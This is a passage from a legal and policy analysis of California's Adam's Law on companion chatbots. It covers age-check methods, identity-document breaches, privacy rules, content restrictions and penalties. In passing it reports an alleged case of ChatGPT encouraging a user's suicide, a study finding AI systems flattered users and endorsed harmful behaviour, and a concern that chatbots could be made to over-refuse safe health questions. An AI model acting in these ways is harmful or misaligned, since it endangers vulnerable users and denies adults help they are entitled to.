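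Behavioural prediction doesn't require users to submit anything, but it gives the operator a reason to keep and analyse more data about their activity. Discord's version uses how long the account has existed, device and activity data, and wider patterns on the platform. OpenAI's also uses the content of conversations.

### Why chatbot conversations are more sensitive

Companion chatbots "glean and track the intimate details and preferences" of their users, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), and millions of people treat them as friends, mentors or romantic partners. A leaked companion chat could reveal far more about a user than a leaked customer list from a film streaming service, because it might describe an affair, a diagnosis or thoughts of suicide in the user's own words, and name other people involved.

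Search histories are sensitive too, but they consist mostly of short queries that could have several explanations, while a chatbot conversation usually includes the explanation. Users may also write more openly to a chatbot than to a friend because they do not expect another person to read their messages.

Someone who steals conversations from an account under a nickname still has to work out who wrote them. If an identity document is attached to the account, the thief also gets a name, a face and often a home address. The added risk is smaller for subscribers who already pay with a card in their own name and for users who have told the chatbot who they are.

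The breaches at Tea, an app on which women anonymously share information about men they date, come closest to exposing identity documents and conversations together. Tea required a selfie and photo identification to register, and The Independent reported that a hack in July 2025 exposed these images along with messages. A second breach, reported on 28 July, leaked an estimated 1.1 million private messages, which included locations and phone numbers (Kennedys' *Spilling the tea on ID risk* describes both breaches). Tea was not checking ages, but a chatbot operator that stored identity documents with conversations would hold similar data.

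Adam's Law will require operators to keep some conversations longer. Its duty to preserve records for three years applies after serious self-harm and also after an operator warns a parent about an imminent risk of suicide or self-harm. The enacted text on GovBuddy forbids deleting the child's account in the meantime. Families may need these records as evidence, but they are among the most sensitive conversations an operator has, which is a good reason not to keep a face scan or document from an age check with them.

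Adam's Law limits the selling and sharing of information from conversations only for child users. If a service determines each user's age, an adult may hand over an identity document and then receive none of those protections, though general privacy laws may still apply.

### Proving age without revealing identity

A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof can avoid most of this data collection. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

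Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of his two balls is red and the other green. Ben puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Ana which he did. If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

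An age proof replaces the balls with calculations on a phone. A typical design works as follows:

1. An issuer, such as a state's motor vehicle department, checks a person's identity once and puts a digital credential on their phone. The credential contains the birth date and carries the issuer's digital signature, which nobody else can forge. It is also tied to a secret key that stays inside the phone.
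2. When the person asks for the adult version of a chatbot, the operator sends the phone a request for proof of age and a new random number.
3. The phone calculates a proof that it has a credential signed by a trusted issuer, that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago, and that the phone used the matching secret key to respond to this random number.
4. The operator checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It learns that the user is over 18, but does not receive the name, the birth date or the credential.

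The random number prevents anyone from reusing a copied proof. The proof also hides the issuer's signature. An ordinary digital licence can send just the fact that its holder is over 18, but if it attaches the same signature each time, two websites could compare records and find that the same person had visited both.

The method still requires a trusted issuer, a compatible phone and an operator whose website accepts the proof. Someone without an identity document usually cannot get the credential. A teenager who can unlock a parent's phone might be able to use the parent's credential. The proof also does not hide other identifying data, so an operator that has the user's email address and payment card still knows who the user is.

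Issuers can suffer breaches too. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* reports that a 2026 breach at ANTS, the agency that issues French identity documents, affected 11.7 million people. Argentina's national identity system leaked 45 million records, including document scans and selfies. These agencies would hold the data even without online age checks, so the proofs add little to that risk.

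Zero-knowledge age proofs are still at an early stage of deployment. Google announced them for its Wallet app in 2025 and published the underlying code that July. The European Commission released a prototype age-verification app the same month for testing in Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain, and planned to add zero-knowledge proofs later. The best-known checks on chat services, those of OpenAI and Discord, instead rely on face images and identity documents. Discord has also been developing a payment-card option.

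### What has leaked, and why companies still had it

In October 2025 Discord disclosed that someone had hacked a customer-service contractor and wanted a ransom. The breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals about age. The stolen data may also have included names, email and IP addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards.

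The number of people affected is disputed. Biometric Update's *Discord partner’s manual age verification data breach includes selfies* reports claims that the hackers had data from 5.5 million users and up to two million identity documents. Hackers may exaggerate to get a ransom, and a company may be cautious about what it confirms. The source of the leak is also disputed. Discord named the contractor 5CA, which replied that the incident "occurred outside of our systems" (Dataconomy's *Discord and 5CA can't agree on who leaked 70,000 government ID photos* (2025)).

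Discord had promised on its support website to delete identity documents directly after confirming a user's age group. But users who appealed against a face scan sent their documents through the company's general support system, and the photographs were still there when attackers breached it. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* notes that the authorities behind age-check rules neither require nor recommend storing the documents, and that the final report on Australia's age-assurance trial had warned about over-retention only weeks earlier. Discord has since moved document checks to specialist companies.

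A much larger leak became public on 1 September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found a criminal service selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, along with over ten million identity cards and at least 579,000 medical cards. The journalist Brian Krebs searched the service for friends and relatives who had agreed to help. All nine whose licences he found had been travelling on or near the dates attached to their scans. He traced the images to IDScan.net, a company that checks identity documents for other businesses.

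IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September, but did not say how many people it affected. According to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, the company said that intruders may have copied information that customers stored in their IDScan cloud accounts, and it instructed search engines not to list the notice. The 153 million scans that hackers offered may cover fewer people, since someone who rents cars regularly could appear more than once.

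The scans that Krebs could trace came from in-person checks, mainly at car rental counters and in one case probably at a cannabis shop, so they are evidence about companies that store identity documents rather than about online age checks in particular. It is unclear why IDScan still had so many scans. Caesars Entertainment, a former client, told Krebs that it had not authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts.

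A leaked licence is hard to replace with something safer, and criminals can use it to open credit in the owner's name. A researcher told Krebs that the images could also expose people hiding from a violent partner. After an earlier breach at another verification company, AU10TIX, EFF listed phishing and blackmail among the dangers. Blackmail would be a greater threat if the thief also had the victim's chatbot conversations.

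### What the draft California rules would limit

Section 561(e) of the Attorney General's proposed rules for SB 976 restricts what companies may do with age-check data. As the California Department of Justice explains it, an operator must:

- collect no more data than it needs to comply
- use the data only to comply with the rules
- collect and store it with industry-standard security
- keep it for the minimum time necessary, then delete it immediately

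Deletion would have helped most at Discord. If the contractor had deleted each document after deciding the appeal, the attackers would have found only those from open cases. The draft leaves some doubt about whether its time limit on keeping data applies to appeals. The limits cover data that an operator collects to comply with the regulations, which would include documents collected for an appeal. But the Department describes the time limit as the time an operator needs to comply with "this section", and appeals are in a different section. The safest course is to delete the documents as soon as the appeal ends.

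An operator may want to keep proof that it checked someone's age in case a prosecutor asks. It can record the result, the method and the date without keeping the selfie or document. The draft's testing requirement creates a harder problem, because a company could argue that it needs to keep users' face scans to measure how accurate its age checks are. Testing with paid volunteers would remove that need.

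The limits fit behavioural prediction poorly. An operator collects conversations to run the chatbot, so it could argue that section 561(e) covers only the age prediction, not the messages used to make it. Immediate deletion also makes little sense for a system that keeps revising its estimate. The operator could reduce the loss of privacy by keeping only the latest estimate and deleting the intermediate data.

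The draft limits probably bind chatbot operators, because they are in the section that defines a reasonable determination. SB 976's own rule on purpose and deletion is less certain to apply, because it is in section 27001(b), which Adam's Law does not cite. No court or regulator has ruled on either point.

### EFF's objections and EPIC's answer

EFF and EPIC both campaign for privacy but disagree about whether any age-check mandate can respect it. EFF wants lawmakers to abandon the mandates. EPIC supports SB 976, has filed briefs defending it in court and praises most of the draft rules.

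Much of EFF's case concerns anonymity. Abuse survivors, political dissidents and LGBTQ+ young people often rely on pseudonyms, and some will leave a service rather than upload a face scan or document. A company's promise to store the document separately from the account may not persuade them, because they cannot verify it. Others may stay but write less freely. EFF does not measure how many people would react this way, but the concern is plausible for companion chatbots, where people may discuss things they have told nobody else.

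The privacy objection is strong against identity documents and face scans on a company's servers, but much weaker against the device signal, because an age bracket does not identify anyone. A cryptographic proof hides the user's identity from the operator, but users asked to open their digital licence may not understand or trust that. Behavioural prediction does not require the user's identity, though people might censor themselves if they know software is judging their age from what they write.

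EFF also objects that document checks exclude people. In its letter to the Attorney General, it cites an estimate that over 34.5 million adult US citizens have neither a driving licence nor a state identity card with their current name or address. It adds that 43% of transgender Americans lack documents that correctly show their name or gender, so a check could reveal something they have kept private. Checking credit cards instead would also exclude people, because nearly one in five US households has none.

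Cryptographic proofs protect the privacy of people who have good documents but, like document uploads, don't help people without them, because the credential normally depends on an official record. The device signal and face scans require no document from the user, although scans fail some people for other reasons. The draft's ban on making government identification the only method therefore answers part of EFF's objection, provided the alternative works for the people who need it.

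EPIC argues that age checks can respect privacy if the law limits the data involved, makes companies use data they already have, and lets users choose the method. The Discord breach supports deletion rules, but it also supports EFF's distrust, since Discord had already promised to delete the data. A legal duty is stronger than a company's promise because the state can enforce it, but outsiders may not discover a violation until the data leaks.

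EPIC therefore asked the Department to make operators publish how they store age-check data, how long they keep it and which other companies process or receive it, and link to this information whenever they ask a user for an age check. It also wanted operators to collect only what is "strictly necessary". These changes would help users decide whether to take part, but someone would still have to audit whether the operators' descriptions were true.

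EPIC's advice to use existing data first is harder to apply to chatbots than to social networks. EPIC suggests that information a company already uses for marketing or selecting content, and inferences from it, could count as actual knowledge of a user's age. A social network using this information might not need to scan a 40-year-old's face. But much of the information a chatbot operator already has is private conversation, so avoiding the scan could mean analysing intimate messages. The operator could instead leave out the conversations and use only its other data.

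On the current evidence, EFF is right about stored documents, and EPIC is right that some methods avoid storing them. An operator that checks ages can limit the loss of privacy by relying on the device signal when available and offering browser users a face scan that runs on their own device. It should add cryptographic proofs when enough of its users have the credentials, and accept documents mainly from people for whom the other methods fail.

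## Applying the child protections to every user

An operator that does not want to collect face scans or identity documents can choose the protect-all route, which requires no age check. From July 2027, an operator that chooses this route must give every user the protections that the legislature wrote for children in sections 21812(d) and 21813. Some of these protections barely affect adults, but others remove what many adults want from a companion chatbot.

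### The protections an adult would receive

The table covers every protection in the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces.

| Protection | What the operator must do | Effect on an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Refer users at risk to crisis services and respond to imminent threats of suicide or self-harm | Small, because SB 243 already requires referrals for all users |
| Safeguards | Provide usage reminders, clear disclosures and other features suited to the risks | Occasional interruptions |
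| Locked defaults | Turn off memory and push notifications; allow one hour per session and two hours per day | Large for regular users |
| Parental controls | Let parents adjust the defaults and block children under 16; promote these controls | Irrelevant messages |
| AI notices | Repeat during long conversations, in language suited to a child, that the chatbot is AI | Small, except in role-play |
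| Content rules | Take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output | Varies from none to very large |
| Clear interface | Make safety features easy to find and use, and test them with children and parents | None, or slightly helpful |
| Incident reports | Let outsiders report risks to children | None |
| Advertising limits | Label all advertisements; do not target them using personal information from chats or activity on other services | More privacy |
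| Data limits | Never sell personal information from chats, and use it only for the service, safety and legal needs | More privacy |
| Ban on dark patterns | Avoid manipulative designs for the features and controls above | Helpful |

Some of these duties make little sense for an adult audience. A companion website for retired people would have to test its safety features on children and parents by 1 January 2028. It would also have to promote parental controls, although hardly any of its users would have a parent managing their account.

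The crisis rules are easier to apply to adults. When an operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it can either notify a linked parent or give the user a direct way to reach 988, the US crisis line. For an adult, it would provide the crisis line.

### Life with the locked defaults

Persistent memory means that a chatbot uses earlier conversations in later ones. Without it, a companion cannot ask how last week's job interview went unless the user mentions it again. The definition excludes information needed to identify a user or apply the user's preferences, so a companion could probably keep the name, voice and personality the user chose. An operator that invited users to enter their life story as a "preference" would have a weaker claim to this exclusion.

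The memory rules are looser for children aged 16 and 17. They can resume a stored conversation as long as the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. The operator can apparently even turn memory on by default for this group if it has effective guardrails. But an operator that does not know whether a user is 12 or 45 cannot safely use the looser rules, so adults would get the settings for children under 16 and might have to start a new conversation on every visit. No court or regulator has considered this reading.

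The version of the bill that the Assembly privacy committee's staff analysed in July required operators to delete conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot use memory. The enacted text does not require deletion, so adults may still be able to read their old conversations even though the chatbot cannot use them.

The July version banned notifications only during certain hours, which TechNet described as the early morning and school hours, but the enacted default turns them off all day. A companion could no longer send a good-morning message, and an assistant could not tell a user that a long research task had finished.

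The one-hour limit applies to a "single continuous usage session", while the two-hour limit applies to the total time spent "chatting" with any of the operator's companion chatbots that day. Someone who leaves a companion open while working might use up the hour without using much of the daily allowance. The law does not specify how long a break must last before a new session can begin, so each operator will have to choose.

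### Whom the time limits would affect

Most users of general-purpose assistants would rarely reach either limit. In June 2025, 10% of ChatGPT's users spent at least 30 minutes a day in the app, according to Apptopia's *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* (2025), so the share who spent two hours must have been smaller. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, averaged 34.7 minutes per daily user in January 2026, more than any of its rivals.

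A small group of very heavy users raises these averages. Blacker (2026) reports in *Gen AI Chatbots* that the top tenth of users by time spent averaged 139 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 186 on Claude in December 2025. If Claude's overall average and its top-tenth average are comparable, the top tenth accounted for more than half of all time spent on Claude, and everyone else averaged about 18 minutes a day.

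Blacker suspects that people who spend three hours a day on Claude have built it into their work. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, the daily limit could stop a freelance programmer in the middle of a job. The limit would not affect employees using a chatbot their employer provides only for work, because Adam's Law excludes such chatbots.

People spend much longer on dedicated companion apps. Apptopia estimated in mid-2025 that Character.AI's users averaged almost two and a half hours a day, which is above the daily limit. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave an average of 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The averages may cover different groups of users. Even if the lower one is right, a substantial minority probably exceeded two hours. Most of Character.AI's users were in their twenties or younger, and some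 were minors, so neither figure shows how long adults in general use companions.

Users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, also have long sessions. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports on the first 28 days of 1,000 users who were still active in their fourth week. On average they had 28.5 sessions and spent 1,928 minutes in the app, or 68 minutes per session and about 155 minutes on each day they used it. But they sent only about one message every three minutes, so the totals may include time when the app was open but idle. The sample excluded people who stopped using Ash before the fourth week, who had presumably used it less.

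Many people who try a companion use it very little. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) collected chat histories from 130 users of Character.AI and Replika. The mean was 439 conversational turns per person, but the median was 47. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts found that 20.2% of the adults they surveyed had used an AI companion at least once. Of those, 7.6% used one daily, or about 1.5% of all adults surveyed.

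The limits would therefore affect few adults, but they are the operator's most committed users. Their number may be growing, since Sensor Tower (2026) projected that the total time people spend on generative AI apps would more than double in a year. However, much of that growth could come from new users who each spend only a few minutes.

Some heavy users might benefit from a limit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed US users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is weak evidence that a time limit would help, because only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. The researchers also measured in-person contact only in that survey, so loneliness may have come first and led people to use the companion more.

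The Assembly privacy committee's staff also list an adult's death among those that have led to lawsuits. A 23-year-old Texan died by suicide in July 2025, allegedly after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged him. A one-hour limit would have interrupted that conversation, though nobody can know whether this would have saved him. The crisis protocol and the ban on encouraging suicide address the danger more directly.

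### Romance, emotional support and health advice

The content rules are written for children, but protecting all users as minors extends them to every user. They require "reasonable measures" to prevent the outputs below, so one lapse by the chatbot does not necessarily violate them.

| What the chatbot must not do | Cost to adults |
|---|---|
| Encourage self-harm, suicidal thoughts, disordered eating, drug or alcohol use, or serious harm to others | Low, apart from advice about alcohol |
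| Attempt to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless it is a regulated medical device | High for some |
| Engage in obscene matter or sexual abuse material | Low for most |
| Depict the user or anyone else in such material, including in sexual deepfakes | Low for most |
| Discourage the user from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult | None |
| Discourage breaks or suggest that the user needs to return often | None |
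| Claim to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human | High for companion users |
| Ask for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship | None |
| Show advertisements in chat that break the advertising limits | None |
| Express or simulate romantic interest in the user | High for companion users |
| Claim to understand the user because of a special relationship | Moderate |
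| Encourage the user to rely on it for emotional support | Moderate |
| Use excessive praise or flattery | None, though some may miss it |
| Encourage the user to get round parental controls or hide their use | None |

The ban on romance would remove a main feature of products such as Replika and Nomi. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis mentions "paywalled intimacy options", so some adults are paying for what the operator would have to withdraw. The ban covers romantic interest in the user, so a novelist should still be able to write a love scene between two characters with the chatbot's help. The ban is harder to apply when the user plays one of the characters. Such role-play is common, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* set aside 41 of 155 transcripts because they consisted entirely of role-played stories.

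Some erotic writing might still be allowed, because "obscene matter" does not legally cover all sexual content. TechNet complained that this standard differed meaningfully from the "sexually explicit conduct" standard in SB 243. An operator that wanted to keep erotic stories but prevent its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in the user would have to make a fine distinction between the two in every conversation.

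A companion also could not claim to have feelings, which probably rules out "I missed you" even when the user knows the chatbot is software. Research quoted by the privacy committee's staff found that many users are fully aware of this when they reflect on it, but still find the relationship meaningful. These users would learn nothing new from an AI notice, and the ban would remove part of a fiction they chose.

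How much users would lose depends heavily on the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. The rules on romance and emotion would remove most of what many Replika users value in the product, but many ChatGPT users would hardly notice them.

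Emotional support remains legal. The chatbot can listen to someone who has just lost a parent, but it cannot encourage that person to depend on it. It can also be friendly. CFT, a teachers' union, asked the legislature to ban simulated friendship with children, but the enacted text does not go that far. The law therefore still allows meaningful conversation, which a quarter of regular chatbot users in the UK look for, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

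The flattery rule may benefit adults most. The committee's staff cite a study in *Science* in which AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by users 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it. They also trusted flattering chatbots more, so some users might complain about reduced flattery even though it was good for them.

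The health rule burdens general-purpose assistants the most. If a runner describes a sore knee, the chatbot can presumably explain common injuries, but telling the runner that they have one of them looks like a diagnosis. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the words "diagnose or treat" do not separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant exchanges. A cautious operator might make its chatbot refuse many questions that adults can safely ask. A mental-health service such as Ash, if the law covers it, would have to qualify as a regulated medical device or avoid anything that amounts to treatment.

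The rule on alcohol could affect ordinary use even more. Recommending a wine to go with dinner arguably encourages the user to drink, which is sensible to prevent if the user is 14 but strange if the user is 40.

### Advertising and data

Adults would mostly benefit from the advertising and data limits. If someone confided in a chatbot about their divorce, the operator could not use that to show them advertisements for lawyers the next day. It could still base advertisements on the user's age, approximate location or device, or on a product they showed interest in during the current session. Someone who asks which shoes to run in could see a labelled running shoe advertisement.

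It is unclear whether an operator could train new AI models on users' conversations. The law allows only uses that are necessary to provide or maintain a service the user requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal needs. Training a future product does not seem necessary to provide the current conversation, but an operator could argue that it helps to maintain the service. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the legislature to prohibit training on children's conversations, but the final text contains no rule that mentions training. If an operator protects all users as minors, the same uncertainty applies to adults' conversations.

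### Unlocking the settings for known adults

An operator on the protect-all route may change the locked defaults only if it has "actual knowledge the user is not a child". This exception covers only the defaults. As written, an operator that knows a user is 45 may turn on memory and notifications and remove the time limits, but its chatbot still must not express romantic interest in that user or diagnose a rash. The AI notices and the limits on advertising and data also still apply. The legislature may have accepted this in exchange for avoiding age checks, or it may not have considered known adults. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's summary of the April version mentions no exception for them.

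The wording also makes it unclear whether parents can change the defaults on a protect-all service. Section 21812(d) lets a parent adjust each default, but section 21811(b) forbids any change unless the user is known not to be a child. Under a literal reading, the parents of a 15-year-old could not extend the time limit on a protect-all service, although they could on a service that determines ages. A court would more likely let parents use the controls, because the operator has to provide and promote them.

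A facial age estimate probably does not give an operator actual knowledge by itself. Under the determination route in Adam's Law, a reasonable determination is enough when there is no device signal, but the exception for the locked defaults mentions only actual knowledge. The legislature used both standards in the same section, which suggests that it meant them to differ. SB 976 also treats knowing that someone is an adult and having "reasonably determined" it as separate grounds.

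The opposite argument is strongest for older users. If a scan with good safeguards estimates that someone is 60, there is little doubt that they are over 18. An estimate of 26 leaves more doubt, because scans estimate some 17-year-olds to be 26. An identity document matched to a live face is better evidence than either estimate. The device signal is the safest basis, because it counts as actual knowledge even if the age is wrong. No court or regulator has applied the exception to any of these methods.

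Oddly, a sound face scan can give a browser user the whole adult version, including romance, on the determination route, but the same scan might not even be enough to turn on memory on the protect-all route. An operator willing to scan faces therefore has little reason to choose the protect-all route.

### An app and a website compared

An operator with an app also gains less from the protect-all route than it seems to, because it still learns which users are children and which are adults. The Digital Age Assurance Act, in the amended text on CalMatters, requires app developers to request the age signal whichever route they choose under Adam's Law, and to use it to comply with other laws that apply to them.

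For users who send a signal, the operator has already done what the first step of the determination route requires, so choosing to protect everyone saves it work only for users without a signal. That choice also prevents it from offering adults the full version.

Suppose one company offers a companion only as an app and another offers one only on a website. Each has a 45-year-old user and a 15-year-old user. The next table shows what each user could receive from July 2027.

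| | App, protect-all | App, determination | Website, protect-all | Website, determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age data the operator gets | Age bracket | Age bracket | None | Result of an age check |
| Memory and unlimited time for the 45-year-old | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked without proof of age | Allowed after a check |
| Romance for the 45-year-old | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed after a check |
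| A 15-year-old with an accurate result | Child protections | Child protections, or no access | Child protections | Child protections, or no access |
| A 15-year-old who passes as an adult | Content rules and data limits remain | Adult version | Not applicable | Adult version |

As the bottom row shows, the main advantage of protecting everyone in an app is that the content rules still apply if a teenager's phone sends "18 and over". The exception permits the operator to unlock the four defaults but doesn't require it to, so a cautious operator could leave the time limits on for everyone or ask for more evidence before removing them.

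The website gains more from this route because it receives no ages and would not have to check them. But it also has no easy way to learn that a user is an adult. The 45-year-old could not turn on memory by typing a birth date and would probably have to show an identity document. Most users would presumably accept the restrictions or leave.

The website's operator could not rely on a device's age signal even if browsers began to offer one. Adam's Law does not require an operator that protects every user as a minor to determine ages, so the other law's ban on unnecessary requests for the signal might force the operator to switch to determining ages before requesting it. No court has tested this reading of how the two laws combine.

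Operators with users outside California may need age checks anyway. According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for every publicly available conversational AI service. They expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both states' laws. A website that serves both states could protect every Californian as a minor and still have to estimate the ages of its Colorado users, which would remove much of the saving.

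### Privacy without an age check

A website that protects every user as a minor avoids collecting the most sensitive data used in age checks. No outside company receives a user's face or passport, and the operator holds no documents from age checks that a breach could expose. Adults also get the limits on advertising and data.

Protecting every user as a minor reduces data collection less for an app, because the app receives the age signal either way. An operator that relies on the signal to determine ages collects hardly more information than one that protects everyone.

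Applying the child protections to every user does not make a service anonymous, because the operator has to recognise returning users to enforce a two-hour daily limit. A website without accounts could store a timer in the browser, but clearing the browser's data would reset it. Requiring an account would work better, though users could open several. An account would also give the operator a lasting record that connects one person's conversations, which a visitor to an account-free website might have avoided.

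An operator can reduce the loss of privacy because it needs only a random account number and a count of the minutes used that day, not a name or telephone number. It can delete the count at midnight. The law does not specify how hard an operator must work to stop users from evading the limit. A timer on the user's device protects privacy best, but a prosecutor might consider it too easy to defeat.

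The crisis rules require the operator to detect signs of danger in what users write. SB 243 already requires a referral when any user expresses suicidal thoughts, so operators must do some monitoring whether or not they determine users' ages. Adam's Law also requires them to judge whether a threat is credible and imminent. Software can flag such messages, but some operators will want an employee to read the conversation before they act. If they apply the child protections to every user, the employee will often be reading an adult's conversation.

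The duty to preserve certain conversations about self-harm for three years covers only child users, so an operator that does not know which users are children cannot be sure which records it must keep. It may keep everyone's to be safe, or keep only those where the conversation or other information suggests the user is a child and risk deleting some it should have preserved.

### Checking some users and protecting the rest

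Many operators will prefer a mixed design that determines age where possible and treats everyone else as a child. If known adults get the full adult version, this design falls under the determination route, because the protect-all route applies the content rules to all users, including known adults.

The wording of section 21811(a) supports this classification. It refers to determining the age of "a user", so an operator can apply the section to one person at a time and keep the child protections for anyone it has not determined to be an adult.

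This approach is weakest when the operator never offers a browser user an age check, because a prosecutor could argue that the operator followed neither route for that person. The operator can largely answer this argument by offering every browser user a check and letting them decline.

| Design | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Content rules for everyone; locked defaults removed only for known adults | Protect-all |
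| Adult version for people determined to be adults; child protections for everyone else | Determination |
| The same, but with no check available to browser users | Probably determination, with more legal risk |
| Child protections only for suspected minors; adult version for everyone else | Neither, unless the system has positively determined that the others are adults |

These classifications are readings of the statute that no court or regulator has confirmed.

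A company could also split its service into two chatbots, such as a general assistant with the child protections for everyone and a romantic companion that admits only people who pass an age check. The law gives the choice to the "operator", so a strict reading might require the company to choose the same option for all its chatbots. But it defines an operator as someone who makes "a companion chatbot" available, which suggests that the company can choose separately for each one. That argument would be easier to make if the two chatbots had separate accounts and clear boundaries between them.

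The mixed design is more private than checking everyone, because people who are content with the restricted version never have to verify their age. Someone who wants help with a recipe can skip the check, and someone who wants a romantic companion can decide whether it is worth a face scan. Users have less of a free choice if the restricted version is barely usable or interrupts them every few minutes with an offer to verify. Constant prompts might also violate the law's ban on dark patterns, so the operator should put the offer in the settings menu and show it when a user asks for a feature that requires verification.

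## Penalties, and which route suits which operator

Both routes are lawful, so an operator's legal risk depends on how well it carries out the one it picks. Section 21816 of Adam's Law allows two kinds of lawsuit, one by public prosecutors and one by injured children.

### Who can sue, and for what

Public prosecutors, including the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers, can sue over any violation. A court may impose up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The enacted text on GovBuddy sets no minimum and lists no civil penalty for a violation that is neither negligent nor intentional. An operator that took reasonable care should therefore owe no penalty, though the Attorney General could still ask a court to order changes.

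When a local prosecutor wins a penalty, that prosecutor's office receives the money. This could encourage cases that the Attorney General has no time to bring.

A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. They can sue only under section 21812(d)(1) to (5), which covers the crisis protocol, safeguards, locked defaults and parental controls, AI notices and content rules. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Families cannot sue under Adam's Law over a careless age check, a skipped audit or an operator's sale of a child's data. Only prosecutors can enforce those duties.

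The version that the Assembly privacy committee analysed in July also allowed punitive damages in both kinds of lawsuit. The enacted text leaves them out, but it preserves claims under other laws. A family could still sue for negligence or over a defective product, and might seek punitive damages in those cases. Anyone injured by a breach of SB 243, including adults, can still sue under that law.

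### Why adults get little from the penalties

The law counts penalties per affected child, so duties owed to adults have little force. Suppose an operator on the protect-all route knows from a device signal that a user is an adult, and its chatbot expresses romantic interest in that user. The operator would break section 21811(b), but the penalty of $5,000 per child would come to zero because no child was affected. The user could not sue under Adam's Law either.

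The duties have more force when the operator does not know its users' ages. If an operator ignores the content rules for everyone, a prosecutor can count the children among its users for whom it ignored them.

Prosecutors may also be able to seek penalties for breaches toward adults under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation regardless of the victim's age. Adam's Law bars private claims under that law but does not mention claims by prosecutors, who could argue that such a breach is an unlawful business practice. No court has considered this argument.

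The penalties also favour strict age checks, because an operator faces no penalty for wrongly classing an adult as a minor. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the stricter setting caught 3,200 more minors and wrongly flagged 92,000 more adults. At $5,000 each, the possible penalties for those minors total $16 million, or about $174 for each extra adult flagged. An operator certain to pay the maximum would therefore choose the stricter setting unless each wrongly flagged adult cost it more than $174. If it saw only a 1% chance of paying, the threshold would fall to $1.74, and losing one month's subscription could cost more than that.

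### What 4,000 missed minors could cost

With its original setting, the same service missed 4,000 minors. If a court found one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $20 million if the violations were negligent and $60 million if they were intentional.

These figures assume one violation per child. The adult version of a chatbot might lack the locked defaults, the repeated AI notices and the content rules, which a prosecutor could count as three violations per child. The negligence ceiling would then also be $60 million. Industry groups complained in July that every missed notice could count separately. The final text still allows a penalty "for each" violation and doesn't define how to count them.

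Section 21811 prescribes how to determine users' ages but does not require every result to be right, so mistaking a minor for an adult does not by itself violate the duty to determine age. An operator violates that duty if its method was unreasonable, for example because it accepted typed birth dates on its website or ignored users who said they were 13.

It is less clear whether the operator also violates the child protections when a reasonable check fails. The law defines a child as anyone under 18, regardless of the check's result, so a 16-year-old misclassified as an adult is still a child who did not receive the protections. The operator could reply that it must protect only children it "permits" to use the chatbot, and that it did not knowingly permit this one. To collect a penalty, a prosecutor would also have to prove negligence or intent.

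The section on children's lawsuits requires only actual harm that resulted from a violation, and does not mention negligence or intent. A careful operator may therefore face more risk from a lawsuit over one badly injured child than from a prosecutor who counts 4,000 minors the operator failed to identify.

### How far the good-faith defence helps

The Digital Age Assurance Act protects developers who comply in good faith from liability for "an erroneous signal". Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 missed minors had phones that sent "18 and over", while the other 1,000 passed a face scan in a browser. If this defence applies to Adam's Law, it would cover the phone signals but not the face scans, reducing the maximum penalty for negligence from $20 million to $5 million.

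The defence's broad wording, in the text on CalMatters, favours applying it to Adam's Law. Section 21817 of Adam's Law does not clearly cancel a defence that another statute provides, although it adds the law's remedies to those in other laws. Its purpose is to stop operators from using Adam's Law to escape other duties. The better reading is that the defence applies when the operator's only mistake was to believe the signal, though no court has confirmed this.

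The defence would seldom change the outcome of a prosecutor's case, because an operator that relied on the signal in good faith is already hard to call negligent. It could decide a child's lawsuit, but it would not excuse an operator whose chatbot encouraged self-harm in breach of SB 243, which protects users of every age.

### Three operators compared

The best route depends on how many users send a signal, what the checks cost and how much the child protections would damage the product. The three operators below, their user numbers and their revenues are invented.

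Prices for age checks vary with volume and method. The examples assume that a face scan costs 50 cents and that everyone who fails it then takes a $2 identity check, which makes no mistakes. The scan's error rates are those NIST measured for Yoti's algorithm at a threshold of 25.

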